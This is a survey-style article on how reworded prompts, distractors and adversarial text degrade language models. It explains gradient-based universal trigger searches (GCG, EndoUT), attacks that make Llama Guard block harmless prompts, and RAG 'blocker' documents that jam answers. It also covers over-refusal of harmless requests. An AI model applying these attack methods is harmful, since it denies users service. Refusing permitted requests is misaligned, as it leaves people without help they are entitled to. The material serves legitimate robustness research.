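| New wording | The same request, phrased differently | 90.4% |
| An extra constraint | Also leave a blank line between paragraphs | 86.5% |
| A changed constraint or task | Write around 450 words | 88.7% |

Only the first kind keeps the request the same. For the second, the program checks only the original constraints, so the extra one acts as a distraction. For the third, the team updated the check to match the new request where necessary. Another language model, given the code for each check, screened out faulty prompts. Dong and colleagues tested this screen on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, and it caught 2,997.

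The reliable@k measure gives a group of k related prompts a score of 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 if it fails any, then averages the scores over all groups. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy on IFEval. With k = 10, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%, the smallest among the 46 models. The score for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%, and the score for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

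Requiring ten passes would lower these scores even if rewording made the prompts no harder. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures cluster in certain groups. In about a fifth of the groups, it failed at least one of the ten versions. The scores in the table imply that its average accuracy over all the individual prompts was between about 89% and 97%. That range includes its 95.9% on the originals, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 does worse on a typical reworded prompt.

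In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, the team changed only the required length, in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail. Unfamiliar wording does not seem to cause such failures, since in tests on two small models, a prompt's perplexity predicted success no better than chance. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations from before it replied did better. Given one prompt the model followed and one it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 76% of the time.

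More computation helped. When a prompt counted as passed if any of a model's several responses was correct, Qwen3-4B needed only three attempts to overtake the best open model in the study. This works because a program can check IFEval's constraints, but most requests have no such program.

### Agents that receive careless instructions

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, so a misreading at the start can affect everything that follows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

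GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The team's prompt robustness score is the accuracy on the rewritten instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A score of 0.80 means a performance drop rate of 20%.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results online, lists scores from 0.76 to 0.96 over both benchmarks. The range is wider on GAIA alone, where Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* lists 12 agents with scores from 0.60 to 0.94. Most of the leading models handled rewritten instructions well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request allows few valid sequences of actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

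When the researchers introduced technical errors such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, most of the same agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. The newest models handled rewritten instructions only modestly better than older ones.

Here too, rewriting can change the task, making it easier or harder. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names both France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. In an airline example from a stronger setting, which the main results do not use, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags that the customer will "have with me", so the agent can no longer tell that they need checking in. When rewriting makes tasks easier, the cap at 1 hides any overall improvement.

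The cap also makes chance variation look like damage. An agent that by chance does better on the rewritten instructions scores 1, while one that does worse scores below 1, so even harmless rewording would give an average below 1. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, this could matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of a different kind of test, separately measures how much a model's results vary when the same prompt is repeated and when irrelevant details change. That design would help here.

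### Size, clean accuracy and the newest models

A high score on clean text is a poor guide to how well a model handles typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting user requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of the similar Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the 28 models with reasonable scores on clean text, putting everything in lower case had no measurable effect, leaving out punctuation had almost none, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

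Model size doesn't reliably predict robustness. In *LANTERN* (2026), Phi-4's score on a reasoning test fell 9.79% when the text was noisy, while the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct improved slightly. Some small models may lose little because they already score close to chance.

Typo rates from different studies are not comparable. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters at a rate of 0.1 cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even though it reasoned step by step. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points on the same benchmark at a rate they also call 0.1. The difference could come from the models or from the programs that made the errors.

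*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests 18 models released on or after 21 July 2026, all newer than GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and the newest model in the agent study (May 2026). Each original prompt has four variants that rename entities, reorder clauses or change the layout. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models failed it, and discarded six originals for which they couldn't find four such variants. This selection makes the variants harder than typical rewordings, so a lower score on them than on the originals would overstate how much ordinary rewording hurts the new models.

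## Can one fixed piece of text make a model fail across many tasks?

A universal trigger is one fixed text that an attacker can add to any prompt, unlike typing errors and rewordings, which differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers have found triggers that cut the scores of small open chat models by tens of points on unrelated tasks. The evidence that triggers work on the strongest commercial models is much weaker. Irrelevant text changes some of these models' answers, but in experiments so far it has usually had little effect on their average scores unless someone wrote it to fit the problem.

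### Searching over tokens

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer on every input in a dataset. Most of their models did a single task, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

Text is awkward to search because it can't change gradually. An attacker can make every pixel of an image slightly darker, but there is no token halfway between "pool" and "lesson". Inside the model, however, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. With access to the model's weights, a program can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small shift in those numbers would change the loss. The loss here is a number that gets lower as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer. The program uses the gradient to estimate what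 would happen if it swapped one token for another:

estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (1, 0) for the old token and (0, 2) for the new one, and the gradient was (0.5, −0.4). The new embedding minus the old one is (−1, 2), so the estimate is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, and the swap looks promising.

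This calculation takes little enough compute to run for every token in the vocabulary. But the gradient's estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the program then tests the most promising candidates on the model itself and keeps the best. It does this for each position in the trigger, then repeats the whole process many times. Because it averages the loss over batches of different inputs, it tends to select tokens that work on all of them.

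Adding three words to positive film reviews lowered one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adding any one of five words cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2% for pairs where the second sentence did follow. The search for these words used two models, and a third model not used in the search lost slightly more accuracy than either. The effect transferred less consistently in reading comprehension, where one piece of added text made the model used in the search give the attacker's chosen answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, compared with between 4.2% and 21.9% for three other models.

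Wallace and colleagues traced some of these failures to the training data. The most effective words for breaking the sentence-pair models were ones that people had often used when writing contradictions for the dataset, so the models had learned to treat them as a sign of contradiction. Words chosen only for that association, without a search, worked almost as well. That explanation is specific to one dataset, and the team left open whether triggers that work across different tasks can be found.

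### Gibberish prompts and their fragility

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) adapted this approach to chat models. It also uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then tests them, but it looks for text that makes the model produce a particular output, and attackers mostly use it for jailbreaks. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used GCG to look for 20-token prompts that would make a model output a chosen sentence. The study tried 800 sentences, from encyclopedia entries to office emails, on four open models. Success rates ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence.

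The prompts look like nonsense to people, and their perplexity is as high as that of random tokens. But they have some structure. Prompts for encyclopedia sentences often contained fragments of the word "Wikipedia", even though the word appeared in none of the target sentences.

These prompts are also fragile. In tests on the two smaller models, removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%, and Cherepanova and Zou suggest doing this as a simple defence. A typing error or formatting change could therefore disable many of the prompts. However, a prompt in this experiment had to produce one exact sentence. A trigger that only has to spoil the answer can succeed in many ways, so it may survive small edits better.

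Such triggers don't reliably work on other models either. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested jailbreak triggers on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Models trained on human preferences between replies were very hard to jailbreak even with triggers optimized directly against them, while models trained only on example replies were easy to jailbreak. These results concern harmful requests, so they give only indirect evidence about ordinary tasks.

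### EndoUT: disrupting the first word

Geiping and colleagues found universal strings that made a model end its reply immediately, but they had chosen that failure in advance. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search could find a damaging trigger without anyone specifying the failure. Their method, EndoUT, comes from China's Academy of Military Sciences.

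It starts from the token with which the model is most likely to begin its reply to an unaltered instruction. The score for a candidate trigger is the rise in that token's negative log-probability once the trigger is in the prompt:

score = −ln(probability with trigger) − [−ln(probability without trigger)]

Suppose a model asked to summarise the pool notice has a 0.60 probability of beginning with "The", and a candidate trigger lowers this to 0.03. The score is 3.51 − 0.51 = 3.00, which means the probability has fallen to a twentieth of its original value. A second candidate that lowers the probability to 0.45 scores 0.29.

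A high score doesn't guarantee a worse answer, since the model might begin with "Here" instead of "The" and still write a perfect summary. But the triggers the team selected had extreme scores, from 33.4 to 62.1. Even a score of 33.4 means the preferred token became more than a hundred trillion times less likely.

Wu and colleagues trained a second, smaller language model to propose short spans of text for 14,824 public instructions, rewarding it for high-scoring spans. The model under attack did not change. For each attacked model, they chose the highest-scoring span before looking at any benchmark results, then added it unaltered to the end of the user's message in every benchmark question. Each span was scored only on the instruction it was proposed for, so the selection did not test whether it would work on other prompts.

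The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, everyday reasoning, truthfulness and, through IFEval, instruction following. Scores fell by 40.2 percentage points on average, and in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On IFEval, they fell by an average of 33.1 points, about half of the clean score.

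The team ran eight other attacks on the same models and benchmarks. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points. It includes ARC, a multiple-choice science test, for comparison.

| Attack | All nine benchmarks | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndoUT | −40.2 | −33.1 | −62.4 |
| GCG | −24.3 | −16.7 | −37.9 |
| System prompt poisoning | −19.1 | +0.6 | −55.2 |
| Hand-written instructions | −12.1 | −20.3 | −1.1 |
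| PromptBench changes | −6.5 | −5.9 | −8.3 |
| AdvPrompter | −3.4 | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| AmpleGCG | −1.8 | −4.3 | −1.1 |
| BEAST | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Universal triggers (2019 method) | +0.4 | −1.3 | +0.3 |

The comparison isn't entirely even. GCG, AdvPrompter, AmpleGCG and BEAST are jailbreak methods, and the team ran each with its original objective, so any loss of utility was a side effect. EndoUT was built to disrupt ordinary replies and, as expected, did more damage. But the hand-written instructions and the PromptBench changes had an advantage that EndoUT lacked, because the team picked the most damaging version for each model and benchmark after seeing the results. EndoUT still did far more harm on average than either.

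### When benchmarks disagree

System prompt poisoning plants text in the system prompt, which requires more access than adding text to a user's message. It raised the average IFEval score by 0.6 points but lowered the ARC score by 55.2. The hand-written instructions lowered the IFEval score by 20.3 points and the ARC score by only 1.1. Which of the two attacks appears more harmful therefore depends on the benchmark a study uses.

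IFEval doesn't penalize wrong answers, which may partly explain the result. It can't fully explain it, because the same attack lowered scores on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, by only 9.3 points. Whatever the cause, a stable IFEval score is poor evidence that a model is still useful under attack.

### Different failures in different models

To see how the models failed under EndoUT, three annotators reviewed 1,000 regressions, 250 from each model. A regression here is a question on which the model scored lower with the trigger than without it. The annotators saw the prompt, the reference answer and both replies, but not the trigger or the model's name.

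| Model | Average change in score | Most common failure | Share of reviewed regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −66.5 | Short collapse: the reply shrinks to almost nothing | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −20.5 | A wrong answer in the proper form | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B | −27.9 | Off-task over-generation: long text on something else | 96.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −45.9 | A format that the scoring program can't read | 62.8% |

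These percentages are shares of the failures, so Mistral went off task in 96.8% of its failures, not of all its replies. Most of Gemma's other regressions were short collapses, which made up 36.4% of all its regressions. Some of Gemma's badly formatted replies may have contained the right answer. If so, the lost points overstate how much the trigger damaged the model's reasoning.

The annotators saw the effects of only one trigger per model, so we can't tell from the table whether Qwen models tend to fall silent and Mistral models tend to ramble, or whether the particular triggers caused those failures. Wu and colleagues have better evidence from a larger set of 24 triggers, six for each model. They used a program to group the failed replies by similarity. For 19 of the 24 triggers, at least 70% of the failed replies fell into a single group. When they pooled all six triggers for a model,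 the largest group held only 19.8% to 48.5% of the failures. So the way a model fails tends to be consistent for a given trigger but can differ between triggers.

### How much depends on the search

Those 24 triggers came from repeating the whole procedure with six different search models. All 24 lowered the average score of the model they targeted, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular search model. But the size of the drop ranged from 1.1 to 66.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the default search model found the trigger that lowered the score by 66.5 points, while the best trigger from the other five lowered it by 30.2.

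The headline figure of 40.2 points comes from the default search model, which did best on average. Across all 24 triggers, the mean loss is 22.8 points, slightly less than the 24.3 points for GCG. EndoUT's lead over the older method therefore depends heavily on which search model an attacker uses. An attacker who could test all six triggers on the benchmarks and keep the most damaging one for each model would cause an average loss of 45.4 points, but would need the feedback that EndoUT is meant to work without.

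Longer triggers weren't better. On Qwen2.5-7B, allowing 64 tokens instead of 32 reduced the loss from 66.5 points to 26.1. A 64-token limit still permits a 32-token trigger, so the 64-token search must have missed a much stronger trigger. Because searches can miss strong triggers, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is safe.

The team also tested the 20 highest-scoring candidates for each model, and all 80 lowered the average score. This is weaker evidence for the method than 80 independent successes would be, because many of the candidates may be similar to one another. The search model had largely stopped exploring by the end of its training, and in a sample of its proposals, the ten most common strings made up between 56% and 93% of the total.

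The trigger's position also mattered. When the team repeated the search, the average loss was 25.1 points for triggers at the start of the message and 27.3 points for triggers at random positions.

### Is the trigger just another instruction?

Wu and colleagues plan to release their code but will share the triggers only with vetted researchers. The public will get hashes, which can be used to confirm a trigger's text but don't reveal it. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents readers from checking what instructions the triggers contain.

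This affects how to interpret the 40.2 points. Suppose a trigger were an instruction to answer in one word, or to write a story instead. Because the trigger is part of the user's message, a model that complied would be following the user's last apparent request. Its benchmark score would collapse, but the trigger would have changed the task, so the experiment would fail the test of task preservation.

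The trigger may contain a competing request. The search rewards text that makes the usual first word of a reply unlikely, and an instruction to do something else does this effectively. The hand-written instructions lowered the models' GSM8K scores by 34.3 points, which shows that ordinary requests can do serious damage. Mistral's failures were nearly all long passages on another subject, as one would expect from a competing request, but a meaningless string could have produced the same pattern. Human readers could settle the question by judging whether each altered prompt still asked for the original task.

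Two other limits make the result less alarming for commercial services. The team searched for a separate trigger for each model, and the search requires the model's next-token probabilities. The team obtained these from open-weight models, and extending the method to models with restricted access remains an open problem.

### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice and ignore irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding ordinary English sentences to mathematics problems. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, the team first attacked DeepSeek V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model. Their program found altered prompts that made V3 answer incorrectly on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. Of these 574 prompts, 114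 (about 20%) also produced a wrong answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model by the same developer.

The team then checked those 114 by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and the model's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. Roughly half of the apparent successes were therefore invalid, so an automatic success rate can greatly overstate how well an attack works.

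They extracted three sentences, or triggers, from the successful prompts that could be appended to any problem: general advice, trivia, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They tried these on 225 new problems. The widely quoted result is that the three triggers combined tripled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the combined rate was 8.0%, or 2.83 times its normal rate.

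Chance failures inflate the combined rate because it counts a problem as failed if the model fails with any of the three triggers. If a model got 1.5% of problems wrong at random, it would fail at least once in three harmless attempts on 4.4% of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Chance alone would probably produce somewhat lower rates, since real errors tend to cluster on hard problems, but the combined rates still can't establish that the triggers work.

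The results for individual triggers avoid that problem. For R1, the advice multiplied errors by 1.7 and the misleading question by 2.0, while the trivia had no effect. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the trivia more than doubles the chance of an error. With a normal error rate of 1.5%, doubling it adds only three or four wrong answers in 225 problems. The most effective sentence wasn't irrelevant, because it proposed a specific number. In one published example, R1 ran into a contradiction and then gave the suggested number as its answer.

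For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Rajeev and colleagues report only that replies got longer. With the triggers, 26.4% of o1's replies and 16.8% of o3-mini's were more than 1.5 times their original length. Reply length varies from run to run even without an attack, so the triggers may not have caused all of these increases.

Passages written for a particular problem do more damage. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passages lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

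When asked to explain their answers, the models did so about as often with the passage as without it, and their final answers still followed from their reasoning, but that reasoning was wrong more often. A user would see a complete, fluent solution with no sign that the added passage had affected it. Each problem needed its own passage, so these passages aren't universal triggers.

How closely the extra text resembles the task seems to matter more than its length. *QMFOL* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell 26.39 points from 76.74%. In a control for prompt length, the model scored 75.69%. *DAGGER* (2026) tested Bangla mathematics problems and found that the most disruptive additions gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while some standard models lost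 up to 40.7.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. On simple arithmetic problems, attention to the irrelevant text was much higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors.

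Neither size nor reasoning training reliably protects a model. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open models handled 32 irrelevant rules, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still answered every puzzle correctly with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a larger reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules.

### Frontier models

Some of the most capable models lose little accuracy when given distractors that affect others more. With 20 irrelevant rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in *QMFOL* fell from 99.65% to 98.78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.94% to 76.56%.

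In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models by placing about 10,000 tokens of meaningless, made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They did not search for words that would lower scores, and they turned the models' reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

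Scores on individual questions changed more than those averages did, because the made-up words made some questions harder for a model and others easier, and the two effects mostly cancelled out. To measure the harm alone, the team calculated the average fall in score among the 10% of questions where it fell most. They then used repeated clean runs to estimate how much of that fall was due to chance, and subtracted it. The remaining fall was at most 12.2 points for GPT-5.5, but reached 26.2 for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark and 53.2 for Mistral Large 3 on another.

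Letting the models reason reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step, the fall among its worst-affected questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, shrank from 19.7 points to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a low level of reasoning, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst falls any further.

The made-up words also affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in two models averaged 0.00 across pairs, so the words' effect on a question in one model did not help predict their effect on it in another. But within GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text, including random web pages and earlier questions and answers, tended to affect some of the same questions.

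## How can text make a model refuse or evade harmless requests?

Some adversarial text makes a model decline a harmless request. The text may make the request look dangerous, set off a separate guard model, or sit in a retrieved document that leads the model to reply that it can't or shouldn't answer. Researchers have also found documents that make a model discuss a question fluently without answering it, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

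### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, one of the earlier benchmarks, has 250 such prompts, all written by hand. OR-Bench uses automatic rewriting instead, which makes it easier to produce a large set.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and found average refusal rates of only 8% on the XSTest benchmark and 12% on OR-Bench. They wanted a harder test, so they built a method that searches for harmless instructions that models refuse.

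The search starts from an instruction in a safety-training dataset. GPT-4o writes variants with a more suspicious context, more sensitive words or stronger emotion, and explains why each variant is still harmless. Acting as a judge, GPT-4o then discards any it considers unsafe. A program scores the rest by their effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combines the best ones into new candidates and repeats the process. It sometimes moves to a lower-scoring candidate to avoid getting stuck.

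The obvious score would be the probability that Llama refuses. That is hard to estimate, because a refusal can take many wordings and the probability of any exact wording is tiny. Wu and colleagues sample several replies to each candidate and calculate a substitute:

score = average over replies of [ln(probability that the reply is a refusal) + λ × average log-probability of the reply's tokens]

A small classifier supplies the first probability, Llama's token probabilities supply the second term, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 1, the classifier gives a 90% probability that a reply is a refusal, and Llama gave each token in the reply a probability of 0.8. The score is −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. If the token probabilities were 0.4, the score would be −0.11 − 0.92 = −1.03. The search therefore favours prompts for which Llama assigns high probability to a refusal. The score comes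 from a lower bound on the quantity the team wanted, so a higher score usually, but not always, means that a refusal is more likely.

From 800 starting instructions, the team obtained 582 test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | EVOREFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 19% | 18% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in the search) | 13% | 5% | 65% |
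| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 9% | 27% |
| Gemma-7B | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 4% | 12% |
| **Average** | 8% | 12% | 35% |

The abstract reports a refusal rate 85% higher than on the next-hardest benchmark (35% against 19%). Part of that gap comes from Llama, the model the search targeted. Without Llama, the averages are 31% and 20%, so the prompts still draw more refusals from models that weren't used to score them.

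Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Three annotators rated 93% of the prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. The debatable and unsafe prompts hardly affect the result for Claude 3.5, but they could explain much of Mistral's 12% refusal rate. Oddly, GPT-4o refused 27% of the prompts even though it had judged them all safe. As a judge, however, it had an explanation of why each prompt was harmless, which a user's request doesn't include.

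These rates don't measure a drop from a clean baseline, because the search changes what the user is asking for, so there is no unaltered version of the same request to compare with. The search also selects prompts that get refused, so the 35% is weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused.

Wu and colleagues used gradients to find which words most influenced Llama's refusals. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, those two words had an especially strong influence. When the team changed them to "bold" and "burst", the model complied.

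Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning Llama on the safety dataset alone raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 11% to 47%. With 3,000 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts and helpful answers added to the dataset, the rate was 6%. That version still refused at least 96% of the prompts on two jailbreak benchmarks and 74% on a third, up from 53% before any fine-tuning.

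### Setting off a guard model

If an attacker can make a guard model flag harmless requests, users lose access to the service even though nothing is wrong with the chat model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested this in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) on Llama Guard, Meta's family of open guard models. They assumed that the attacker could insert text into the prompt template in a user's software, for instance by tampering with a settings file, so that the text would accompany every request.

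The team searched for text that would make the guard classify harmless prompts as unsafe, favouring short text that bore little resemblance to a known harmful request. The guard normally accepted these prompts, which included general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They used some of the prompts for the search and kept others for the test. The table gives the share of test prompts that the inserted text blocked, averaged over 20 repeats of each search.

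| Target | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

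The abstract's figure of over 97% with about 30 characters is for Llama Guard 3, when the attacker has white-box access and adds text made only of English words at the end of the prompt. It is fair to assume a fixed position for this attacker, because templates rarely change. The attack also worked better on short requests than on long ones.

A guard might be right to flag text that still contained traces of a harmful request. To test whether toxic words explained the blocking, Zhang and colleagues banned a list of them from the search. The inserted text grew to about 49 characters but still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of prompts, so openly toxic words can't be the whole explanation.

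GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are chat models, so an attack on them succeeds when the model itself refuses the prompt. Text found using Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 block 65.8% of prompts, but made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7%. The team suggests that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons step by step. This is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and its size or training could equally explain the resistance.

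Two existing defences reduced the attack's success on the guards but made the guards much less accurate. With no attack under way, they caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

### Defences that react to surface cues

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested five guard models that detect prompt injection. They used 113 harmless prompts from an existing benchmark, each containing three words common in attacks, rather than searching for the most damaging text. They counted a refusal whenever a guard labelled a prompt as an injection, then removed those words and ran the guards again.

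| Guard model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the abstract, inserting a single such word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure evidently comes from LakeraGuard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5%, but those rates are for two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set contains three of the words. The last two columns are a better test because they compare the same prompts with and without the words. Removing the words lowered the refusal rate by 30 points for ProtectAIv2, about 11 for LakeraGuard, and less than one (a single prompt out of 113) for Deepset. So some guards react to particular words,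 but for most of these five the words explain only a minority of the refusals.

Li and colleagues also tested two defences that change the chat model itself. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to obey instructions in one part of the prompt and ignore any in the part reserved for data. The team gave defended versions of Llama 3 and Mistral two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. These are the refusal rates on questions from MMLU:

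| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In this test, a refusal is any response from which no valid answer can be extracted. This includes open refusals, empty responses, and responses that stop after the first question or give the second answer in an unreadable format. The 90% is therefore the rate of responses without a valid answer, some of which may not be actual refusals.

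Another problem with the Llama results is that the published prompt template puts the second question in a separate input field, the kind these defences teach a model to treat as data. A model that ignored the question there would be doing what its developers trained it to do, even though the system prompt asked for both answers. The Mistral prompts put both questions in one user message, so the Mistral results are better evidence that the defences make models neglect later text.

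The undefended models' figures come from prompts with one question each, so they are a poor comparison here. But in a smaller test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

Li and colleagues argue that the training data causes this. Attacks in that data tend to come late in the prompt and use the same few phrases, so a model can learn to recognise them by position and vocabulary without learning what makes them attacks. They also report that defended models lose accuracy on subjects missing from the defence's training data. That evidence is weaker because three of the four averages they give for defended models match those from the two-question test, which suggests that the same results were used for both.

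### What developers report about current models

Developers usually publish a major model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

Outside testers got different results in other subjects. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

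Later cards show that the problem has eased in some models but persists. Anthropic says that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some harmless uses and are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. On cybersecurity test cases in Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

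These statements are comparisons about harmless requests in general, not requests that an attacker has altered to provoke a refusal. OpenAI's statement comes closest to describing a test under attack, because some of the requests it discusses came from adversarial red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a model for weaknesses. But red-teamers mostly try to obtain harmful output, not to plant text that stops a model from answering a harmless request.

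### Documents that block an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, outsiders can sometimes add documents to the collection that the system searches. A business owner might add one to stop the system from summarising bad reviews. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested whether a single "blocker" document could stop a system from answering a chosen question. Their attacker can edit that document repeatedly and see how the system responds, but doesn't know which models the system uses and can't change any other document.

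The team sampled 100 questions from each of two datasets, one built on Wikipedia and the other on web pages. The software gave the model five documents per question, so the blocker document usually had to cause a refusal despite four ordinary ones. A search adjusted the blocker to bring the model's response closer to one of three refusals: that the documents lack the necessary information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading.

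A question counted as jammed if the system answered it without the blocker but not with it. The original answer didn't have to be correct. The table gives each model's lowest and highest jamming rates across both datasets, all three refusals and two retrieval models.

| Model | Questions jammed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% |
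| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% |

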